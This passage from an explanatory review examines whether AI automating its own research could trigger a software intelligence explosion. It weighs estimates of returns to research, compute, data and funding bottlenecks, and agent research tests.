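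Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, E^λ × A^(−β). Doubling effort multiplies this rate by 2^λ, and doubling software divides it by 2^β. The two effects cancel when software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of effort. That ratio is r, the returns to research. Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research by dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of human research effort.

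Now suppose AI takes over all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so E becomes proportional to A, and the equation turns into

dA/dt = A^(1+λ−β)

This has the same form as the equation for the three patterns of growth, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if p is above 1, which means that λ exceeds β and r exceeds 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, growth slows down. To show that self-improvement would fizzle, a critic has to show that β is larger than λ.

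Each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long.

- At r = 1.2, β is about 0.83, and each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last. If the first takes 6 months, the doubling times form a shrinking series that adds up to 6 / (1 − 0.891), or about 55 months, when the model reaches infinity.
- At r = 0.7, β is about 1.43, and each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last. Software keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly.

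| Increase in software level | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 8 times | 25 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| 1,000 times | 27 years | 5 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 million times | about 550 years | 10 years | 4.1 years |
| Infinite | never | never | 4.6 years |

A modest difference in r eventually makes the difference between centuries and months, though the three cases look much alike for about the first year. Crowding also affects the timing, but it doesn't move the threshold. With r still at 1.2 but λ at 0.5, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, and the model reaches the infinite point after 107 months instead of 55.

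### Estimates of r

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gathered estimates of r from several fields. Most come from the research group Epoch, which compared gains in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. For image recognition, Epoch measured effort by the number of researchers in the field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
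|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimizing under simple constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether logical formulas can be satisfied | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson put most weight on image recognition, where the 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4, because the other domains are further from today's leading AI systems. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that r for language models is at least as high. The last row is the least reliable. It divides a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, but few of those programmers and graduates would have been inventing algorithms. Nearly half of the algorithm types in the underlying data hardly improved.

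Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures. Improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and the software that lets a model use tools, combine with better training and might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities, which efficiency figures miss, might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess is then 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when researchers had more computing power for experiments every year, so they cut the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. They call a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" and say nobody can be confident either way.

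The final range runs from half the threshold to twice the threshold, and each adjustment is a judgment large enough to move the answer from one side to the other, so it is hard to draw a firmer conclusion from the numbers. The comparison with hardware somewhat favors proponents. Davidson had earlier put r at about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, though he may have overestimated both. Those estimates are well above the threshold even though chip research has clearly had diminishing returns.

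The value of r will also change. It must be zero at the physical limit of what software can do with given chips, since more research wouldn't help. Eth and Davidson argue that this limit is probably far above the first systems able to automate AI research. Humans are only the first species clever enough to do science, and cleverer minds are possible. Those first systems will also probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs while growing up. If that's right, software can improve a lot before r reaches zero, and the earlier automation arrives, the more likely r is to be above 1 when it does.

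Even an intelligence explosion that fizzles could bring dramatic progress first. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might cut software's doubling time from about six months to one or two, because companies could run the equivalent of millions of good researchers. If the first doubling took 30 days and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about thirtyfold in under a year before the slowdown became obvious.

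### How strong the loop is today

The condition r > 1 applies once AI does all the research. People still do much of it today, so Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to a gain in AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to better software. If the product is above 1, acceleration sustains itself without any growth in staff or chips.

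They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms has roughly tripled each year, as have staff and chips at the leading companies. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Scores rise by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. For the product to exceed 1, each point of capability must make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

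The third ingredient, the productivity gain from each point a model's score rises, has not been measured well. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% a point over the 16 points, below the required 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the shortfall bigger. They also think the gain per point is rising, which could make the average misleading. If the whole gain had come in the last eight points, it would be about 17% a point, above the threshold.

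A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up software progress. At 9% a point, the same model implies that progress would eventually settle at somewhat more than twice the speed that growth in staff and chips alone would produce.

Naam is more pessimistic. He reads the best current data as showing that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If his factor is comparable with Cunningham and colleagues' product, the feedback now adds only about 11% to 25% to the pace of progress. In an October 2026 follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that diminishing returns would remain even if fully autonomous AI did all the research and coding, and that running more agents in parallel also has diminishing returns. He presents his estimate as provisional and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated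 AI.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas (2026) found that AI progress has sped up, but that each unit of it has required more research spending than the one before. Fitting a model of self-improvement, they concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely than if ideas stayed equally easy to find. But nearly everyone in this dispute accepts that ideas get harder to find (β is above zero). Whether spending per unit of progress rises also depends on the unit chosen. On Epoch's scale, each further point takes about 17% more effective compute than the last, so spending per point would rise even if ideas didn't get any harder to find.

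Another reason for doubt is that AI may be good at improving only some parts of its own software. Autonomous agents that optimize algorithms often make quick gains and then stall. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty formalized this pattern in 2026 in their "apple-picking" model of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues show how such gains could produce a growth spurt rather than a lasting acceleration. The processes that AI can't improve would become bottlenecks, and some that it can improve are already near their limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. AI will probably help most where results take little compute to check, as in making models run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where a fair test takes a lot of compute.

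### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is only apparent. Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI replaced every human researcher, while Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is now, as Naam mostly does. The feedback could be too weak to cause an intelligence explosion today because people still do most of the important work, but strong enough once AI does that work. Naam also claims that the feedback would be too weak even with full autonomy, which does conflict with Eth and Davidson's best guess.

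The rest comes from how research effort is measured. If efficiency triples every year, r, the return on research effort, is about 1.6 when effort doubles every year and 1 when it triples. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown at a rate between those two. Staff counts also leave out computing power. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If all that compute counts as research effort, then effort is growing much faster than staff numbers, and r must be lower than estimates based on earlier data.

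Efficiency is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of threefold growth a year, which covers only the first and longest phase of training, but they also cite a tenfold estimate for the whole process. Using the tenfold estimate, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold from 15% a point to about 7%, which their own figure of 9% would exceed. An estimate of two and a half would raise the threshold from 15% to 18%. Their conclusion is weak because it depends on which of two published estimates they use for one input, as they more or less acknowledge.

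Another problem is that researchers usually measure software progress by crediting algorithms with whatever improvement extra compute can't explain, when some of that improvement may depend on having bigger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved training by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithm quality. With compute fixed at 100, raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing. If AI worked this way, a high historical r would be weak evidence that an explosion could happen on fixed chips.

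Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because their employers kept building larger computers. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that work well without more hardware. We can't tell from the historical record what they would find, because few researchers have had to work under that constraint.

### Felten's logarithm

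All these models assume that doubling a system's ability multiplies its research output by some fixed factor. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, questioned that assumption in a January 2018 post on the blog of CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Perhaps designing better machines is like playing chess, where programs' Elo ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years while computing power and the quality of the algorithms grew exponentially. If the growth of intelligence I is proportional only to its logarithm,

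dI/dt = log I

then at a late time T, intelligence is roughly proportional to T × log T. Going from T = 10 to T = 100 multiplies it by about twenty, where plain linear growth would multiply it by ten. That is self-improvement without anything resembling an explosion.

As with Thorstad's use of the same example, the problem is the scale, because Elo is the logarithm of a player's strength. Suppose Felten's I is likewise the logarithm of some underlying strength S. When I grows at the rate log I, it grows only slightly faster than linearly. But for the same sequence of machines, the percentage growth rate of S keeps rising, so S grows slightly faster than exponentially.

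Which scale matters depends on how much more research a machine does when its rating rises by a hundred points, and a chess chart doesn't show that. Felten doesn't claim to know, but he finds returns like those in chess very plausible for machine design, based on his background in the theory of how hard problems are for computers. Like Thorstad, he puts the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion.

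### Ord's condition on the length of the loop

Felten reached his example by first ruling out any growth faster than exponential, because a growth rate can't literally become infinite. The philosopher Toby Ord shows that this step doesn't work in his 2026 paper for Forethought on the dynamics of intelligence explosions. If dA/dt = A × log A, growth overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity. The economists' models leave out this possibility because they use power laws, under which all faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity at a finite date.

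Ord's main result is that capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold. It isn't enough for the generation time, his term for the time each round of improvement takes, to shrink toward zero.

1. The generation times must shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Rounds of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, fit into one year. Rounds of one year, a half, a third and a quarter also shrink toward zero, but their total grows without limit.
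2. The gains must add up to more than any finite amount. They needn't get bigger, and adding the same amount in every round is enough.

So a sudden intelligence explosion depends much more on how quickly each round gets shorter than on how much each round achieves. Eth and Davidson partly anticipated this. If researchers make training 30 times more efficient, they point out, a company could increase scale tenfold and cut the length of a training run to a third. They suggest that if each run is somewhat faster than the last, training times could eventually approach zero. Even that might not satisfy Ord's first condition, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero.

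In the worked example with r = 1.2, the doubling time falls from six months to three after about 27 months, by which time software has improved 64-fold. Suppose a round of improvement always takes at least three months and never brings more than one doubling. Growth then continues as a steady exponential, and software reaches about 37,000 times its starting level at month 55, when the equation without this three-month floor goes to infinity. If each round could bring ever larger gains, the floor would limit growth far less. A system that starts at level 1 and adds the square of its current level in every round goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million, which takes fifteen months at three months a round.

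Ord finds it plausible that progress would go through four phases. It would start as exponential growth at human speed, then accelerate as AI takes over the work and each round of improvement gets shorter. It would then settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed and level off as it nears some limit. Only the second phase has the shape of an explosion, but Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speedup would bring many of the same dangers.

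Ord's paper also argues that an estimate of r can't settle whether growth will run to infinity, because that depends on the whole future course of the feedback and a measurement covers only a short stretch of it. For example, growth of 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive months fits a curve that never reaches infinity in a finite time, even though it looks explosive. Ord would still count a feedback strength above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against. Close to that threshold, though, small differences change the outcome completely, and the available measurements are rough.

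He also gives a reason to think the models behind r may understate the potential for an intelligence explosion. In these models, A stands for efficiency, so the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run grows explosively, but none of them gets any cleverer. Real systems could also work on becoming cleverer, and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive, which makes the models something of a lower bound.

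### Explosive growth with r below 1

If r is below 1 for software, the slower explosions that Forethought describes would still be possible. These also require better chips or more chip factories, and growth theory suggests that the threshold for acceleration is considerably lower with these additions.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, consider a whole economy in which AI can replace human workers. Output is then

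Y = A × K^α

where A is now the general level of technology, K is the stock of capital, including the machines that do the work people used to do, and α measures how output responds to more capital. The economy invests part of its output in capital and part in research, and research has diminishing returns as before. Doubling both kinds of investment eventually multiplies capital by 2 and technology by 2^r, so output rises by a factor of 2^(r+α). If r + α is above 1, twice the investment yields more than twice the output, some of which pays for still more investment, and growth becomes hyperbolic.

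In this model, Bloom and colleagues' figure of 0.32 for r is enough for an explosion as long as α exceeds 0.68, even though it seemed to rule out one driven by research alone. The usual assumption is that α is about 1, since a second set of identical factories with identical workers should produce as much as the first. On this account, growth isn't hyperbolic today because nobody can use profits to manufacture more people. Returns to research do diminish, but adding more factories and workers can help offset this.

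Erdil and Besiroglu then drop research from the model. From 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, they calculate that hardware able to do one person's work would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved 20% of its output could grow by more than 30% a year just by building more AI workers, without any new ideas. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and most of the wear on equipment. If equipment wore out at 30% a year, the economy would have to save about 40% of its output to grow as fast. The calculation also rests on the strong assumption that software uses hardware as well as a brain does.

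In his reply for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond calls explosive growth a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" models, in which the tiniest change in α takes the economy from stagnation to infinity. That criticism applies to the simplest growth models, where the outcome depends on whether α is exactly 1, but not to this one, where growth accelerates for any α above 0.68. The knife-edge case in this model is steady exponential growth, which requires r + α to equal exactly 1.

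Hammond makes a stronger argument when he asks why r should stay at 0.32. Bloom and colleagues estimated it in an economy with a limited supply of researchers, and he expects it to trend toward zero once anyone can add AI workers at will, unless there is a major breakthrough. If r fell to zero, growth could be at most exponential. He also argues that increasing returns in one industry needn't add up to increasing returns across the economy. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits in making better pizza will eventually face customers who want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help with those. Hammond struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. Yet he also writes that "an intelligence explosion is coming", with a large rise in the pace of scientific progress, so he doubts how much of that progress would show up in measured output.

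Erdil and Besiroglu concede part of this because their prediction applies the models well outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them. They give about even odds that widespread automation followed by explosive growth will happen this century.

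## Limits set by computing power, data and money

The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that a company with twice as many AI researchers gets twice as much research done. But most ideas in AI have to be tested on chips, and a software intelligence explosion by definition adds no chips. A million automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting to run tests. Shortages of data and money, and tasks that only people can do, could hold research back in a similar way.

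### How scarce compute limits research

Critics and defenders of the hypothesis both describe the problem with a standard formula from economics, called a production function:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1−a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of research, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labor (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute. ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express it as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, meaning plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, meaning a shortage of either limits the pace of research.

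For complements, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows. Even with unlimited labor, Y can't rise above a^(1/ρ) × K. Suppose a is 0.5 and K and L both start at 1, so Y does too. At ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2K, so an infinite number of researchers would only double the pace of research. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32K.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labor |
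|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

The last four rows are similar with ten times the labor, but range from about 6 to infinity with unlimited labor. The outcome of an intelligence explosion could therefore depend on small differences in ρ that barely show up in the data that companies have produced so far.

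Any ceiling on research effort eventually ends the acceleration, because ideas keep getting harder to find while effort stops growing. But a high ceiling allows a lot of progress first. Suppose a company's software doubles in efficiency every six months, with r at 1.2 and no crowding among researchers, and its research effort jumps straight to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 32 times the starting effort, the company gets six doublings, three years' worth at the old pace, in about ten months before it slows to one doubling every six months again. If the ceiling is twice the starting effort, it gets little more than one doubling before returning to that pace.

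Scarce compute can also prevent an explosion even if it sets no ceiling on the pace of progress. In the bottom row of the table, multiplying labor by a thousand multiplies the pace by only 32, because labor has only half the weight. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch by Ho and Whitfill (2025), puts compute's weight at about two-thirds, based on its share of AI companies' research spending. A doubling of labor then counts as only a third of a doubling of research effort, so r has to exceed 3 instead of 1, and none of the post's estimates does. Eth and Davidson had allowed for the same problem but only halved their figures, which left part of their range above the threshold of 1.

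### Evidence from four AI companies

Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay over the past decade, so we should be able to estimate σ from how AI companies responded. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each for one company in one year. They then measured how compute per employee changed with the ratio of wages to compute prices. If each company chose the cheapest mix of compute and employees, the slope of that relationship (on logarithmic scales) is σ.

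Their first estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes. In that case limited compute wouldn't stop an explosion, and the outcome would depend on r.

For the second estimate, they assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. This number is research compute divided by training compute, so it doesn't rise if training runs grow as fast as the stock of chips. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing unless they had more experiments to run.

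The two estimates point in opposite directions because a unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, while a large experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as its price fell, as they would if it could easily stand in for researchers. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment close to the largest size rose, and companies spent a growing share on those experiments too, as they would if they couldn't do without them.

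The second estimate deserves little weight. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, although they wanted to measure the effect of changing it. They acknowledge that this could make the result badly wrong. The ratio is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. An error in the ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over the years, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

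The first estimate has better data, though the headcounts include people who do no research and many of the wages come from job postings and sites such as Glassdoor. It also varies with the method. Using only the years since 2020 lowers σ to 1.49 (standard error 0.67), and calculating compute prices differently lowers it to 0.89, which makes the inputs complements. Whitfill and Wu nevertheless describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. With equal weights on the two inputs, a σ of 0.89 would put the ceiling at roughly 300 times the present pace, which would eventually stop an explosion, but only after an enormous amount of progress.

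Experiments inside the companies would provide better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper approach, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Ways to do more with the same chips

Critics have often borrowed estimates of ρ from other industries. Epoch, for example, used an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 from American manufacturing, which puts ρ at about −0.4 and the ceiling at about six times today's pace. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson reports that estimates from across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. He thinks the true figure for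 AI research is closer to zero.

One of his reasons is that these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The estimates also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods ρ seems to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms that suddenly gain many workers need time to reorganize around them. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize a laboratory in days or weeks.

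Ordinary estimates also measure the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers could become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. In a survey of eight AI researchers cited by Davidson, the median guess was that AI progress would go six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Better researchers can get more out of each chip by testing ideas on smaller models, choosing experiments more carefully and stopping unpromising ones early. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so its data may be a poor guide to how large these gains could be.

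Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. When a training method becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so K in the formula effectively grows along with L. A critic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that their number stays fixed. Davidson replies that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

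His reply is strong evidence against the extreme view that research can go no faster than the supply of large experiments allows, but it doesn't show that small experiments are enough. Henry Josephson of the University of Chicago reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm. If so, automated researchers could make many small improvements quickly but still have to wait for chips to test the important ones.

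Davidson puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 mainly because a lower value would cap the speed-up from extra researchers at a level he finds implausibly low. He can't believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he doubts that the limit is as low as thirtyfold. This is an intuition about the quantity in dispute, though he formed it partly by asking AI researchers what they would do with unlimited help. Although he is a leading defender of the hypothesis, he puts the chance that AI will improve the efficiency of training at least 100,000-fold in under a year, on existing chips, at only 10% to 40%.

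Compute seems more likely to limit the size of a software intelligence explosion than to prevent one from starting, unless its weight in research is as large as the two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill estimate. At that weight, growth would never accelerate, even at ρ = 0.

### Algorithms that need ever larger computers

Chips limit research in another way if better algorithms help mainly on bigger computers. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. According to a widely used estimate, this reduction was 22,000-fold for language models between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the reduction by training small models with and without the best-known innovations.

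Most innovations improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the innovations together made a small modern model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network most language researchers used before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped.

But the advantage grew with scale. At a higher level of accuracy, which takes more compute to reach, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 29 times as efficient as the LSTM. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the switch to transformers gave a 352-fold gain in efficiency. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88%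 of it comes from the first two changes, which help more at larger scales.

Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. Few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap. The total also falls short of the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5. Still, the experiments show that measured progress depends on which older design is used as the baseline. If developers stopped inventing new methods and only trained larger versions of a good current design each year, efficiency would appear to improve by about 63% a year measured against an LSTM, but not at all measured against an ordinary transformer.

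This could prevent a software intelligence explosion, because a company with a fixed supply of chips would get none of the gains that come from training at a larger scale. Forethought, which is skeptical of most bottlenecks, concedes the point in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It reasons that r would be half as large if algorithms had improved half as fast without growth in training compute. Halving Eth and Davidson's range of 0.5 to 2 leaves nothing above the threshold of 1, though halving would be too large a cut if their correction for fixed chips already covers part of the effect.

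Automated researchers would still have reason to look for algorithms that suit a fixed stock of chips. Since most of the measured progress came from a couple of large changes, they might need only one discovery on the scale of the transformer. But such a discovery can look unimpressive in small experiments, so a company short of compute might miss it. The objection is also weaker against slower kinds of explosion, in which AI helps build more and better chips.

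### Whether training data would run short

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, as Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. If so, an AI that improves algorithms could run out of good data to train its successors on.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his coauthor Han (2026) tested part of this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They trained small models using combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, with one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the gain. The modest gain from recipes fits with what Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale.

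Data's share may be lower in the largest models, which can absorb a lot of mediocre text, whereas small ones benefit from careful selection. Patel and Han also point out that many recipe changes made large training runs possible, which a comparison of small models doesn't capture. But most of the text collections were different selections from the same scrapes of the web, and the gains from choosing better pages are limited. However, AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could be good at choosing data, since they could try many filters and keep whichever gave the best model.

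In its 2026 article, Forethought accepts that the need for data would slow an intelligence explosion, mainly for two reasons. First, developers now improve training data by using human skill, for instance by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to create better examples itself, which takes more thought and compute. Second, people would not yet have written about the new methods that AI invents, whereas today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs.

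Forethought argues that neither problem would stop the acceleration, because each would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. For example, if successive improvements that would have taken 12, 9 and 6.75 months each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 13.5 and about 10 months, so each step would still be shorter than the last.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the handicap stays the same. If superhuman work gets harder to check as it improves, the handicap grows, and if it grew by 40% per step, each step would take longer than the last. Past estimates of r also include the gains from selecting better human data. If those gains ran out and nothing replaced them, by Patel and Han's figures the same effort would produce progress at about a third of the former rate, and r would fall too. Forethought answers that AI can already produce better-than-human training material by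 practicing on problems whose answers are easy to check. This is true of mathematics and coding, but less so of judging which research direction is worth a year's work.

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the news site Transformer, describes a related dispute about unwritten skills. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organization GovAI, argues that much of what people know about running large computing clusters or making chips exists only in their heads. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, Reed expects that gathering enough recordings would take months, that the first attempt to use them would fail, and that such delays could add several years. Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments for training AI, says a shortage of experts holds back the work. For example, an environment that trains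 models to resist hidden malicious instructions needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there aren't many.

Davidson expects AI to get around this by inventing a way to learn as efficiently as people do. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, far less than a self-driving car needs. A learning method can also work in areas it wasn't designed for, as the transformer did when researchers applied it to images and sound. This is a plausible route to mastering the rest of the economy, but it depends on AI having already made a major breakthrough in its own research. Reed doubts that automated researchers will be good at finding new paradigms.

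The evidence suggests that a shortage of data is more likely to delay an intelligence explosion than to prevent it, because AI companies produce more data on AI research than on almost anything else.

### Tasks that stay with people

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled an economy that automates invention. Growth in their model can accelerate without limit only if machines do all the inventing, according to the online research review New Things Under the Sun (2022). Invention involves many tasks, none of which can be skipped. If people still do some of these tasks, and those tasks matter enough, growth settles at a steady rate no matter how good machines get at the rest. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that one such task might be "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing.

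But the share of the work left to people may shrink. If people still do a tenth of it, research can go at most ten times faster, as with Thorstad's bottlenecks, but if they do only a hundredth, it can go up to 100 times faster. Suppose the human share halves every year and AI does the rest instantly. The maximum pace of research then doubles every year, and because ideas keep getting harder to find, software improves at a steady exponential rate. An explosion requires the human share to reach zero, or to shrink faster and faster. A proponent would expect one of these, since better AI can take over more of the remaining tasks.

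Incomplete automation of research prevents an intelligence explosion only until the automation is complete, and research can still speed up a lot before then. Forethought guesses that when AI systems alone could do as much research as people alone, the two together might do about ten times as much as either alone, because they are good at different things.

### Whether the money will last

Compute has grown very quickly because companies keep spending more on it. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing for the project.

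Most of the lenders had some protection. Broadcom and Google, which benefit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if the payments stopped. But investors also lent $4.5 billion for chips without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. By May 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. This seems right for the next few years, but Anthropic is a favorable test because its revenue rose fivefold in five months, and lenders may be less willing to lend if growth stalls.

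The longer-term limit is the size of the economy. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If it tripled every year, it would reach $81 trillion after four years, which is most of what the world now produces in a year. Cunningham and colleagues list the possibility that AI research might "run out of GDP" among the best evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration. Local opposition could stop the growth sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

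The limit would loosen if AI made the economy, or at least the AI companies, grow faster. Better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the one in which AI improves its own algorithms, so the two together could sustain an acceleration even if neither could alone. The loop already operates within companies, but for the economy as a whole it depends on how quickly other businesses find profitable uses for AI.

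Running out of money wouldn't stop a software intelligence explosion that had already begun, because the company would already own the chips it needed. It would delay the start, since AI has come this far partly through ever larger training runs. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* predicted that growth in compute would slow by around 2029, as investment or chip factory capacity ran short. AI chips then took up about 15% of that capacity, which left room for fewer than three doublings before the factories would be making nothing else. The slowdown might take another two or three years to affect AI progress. If AI can't do its own research by then, the remaining steps could take much longer than recent progress suggests.

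## Tests of AI agents doing research

Shortages of chips, data or money would hold back automated researchers only if AI can do research at all. The most direct test is to give a research problem to an AI agent (a model that uses software tools and works through many steps by itself) and have experts judge its work.

### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave it the central question of an AI paper that was not yet public and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

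They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for its own running costs, further credit for experiments on graphics chips, and full internet access.

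The original authors rejected both results, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1. Before the runs, twelve of the study's coauthors had estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept", with a median answer of 30%. Most of them had also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing setups and compiled finished papers almost without human help.

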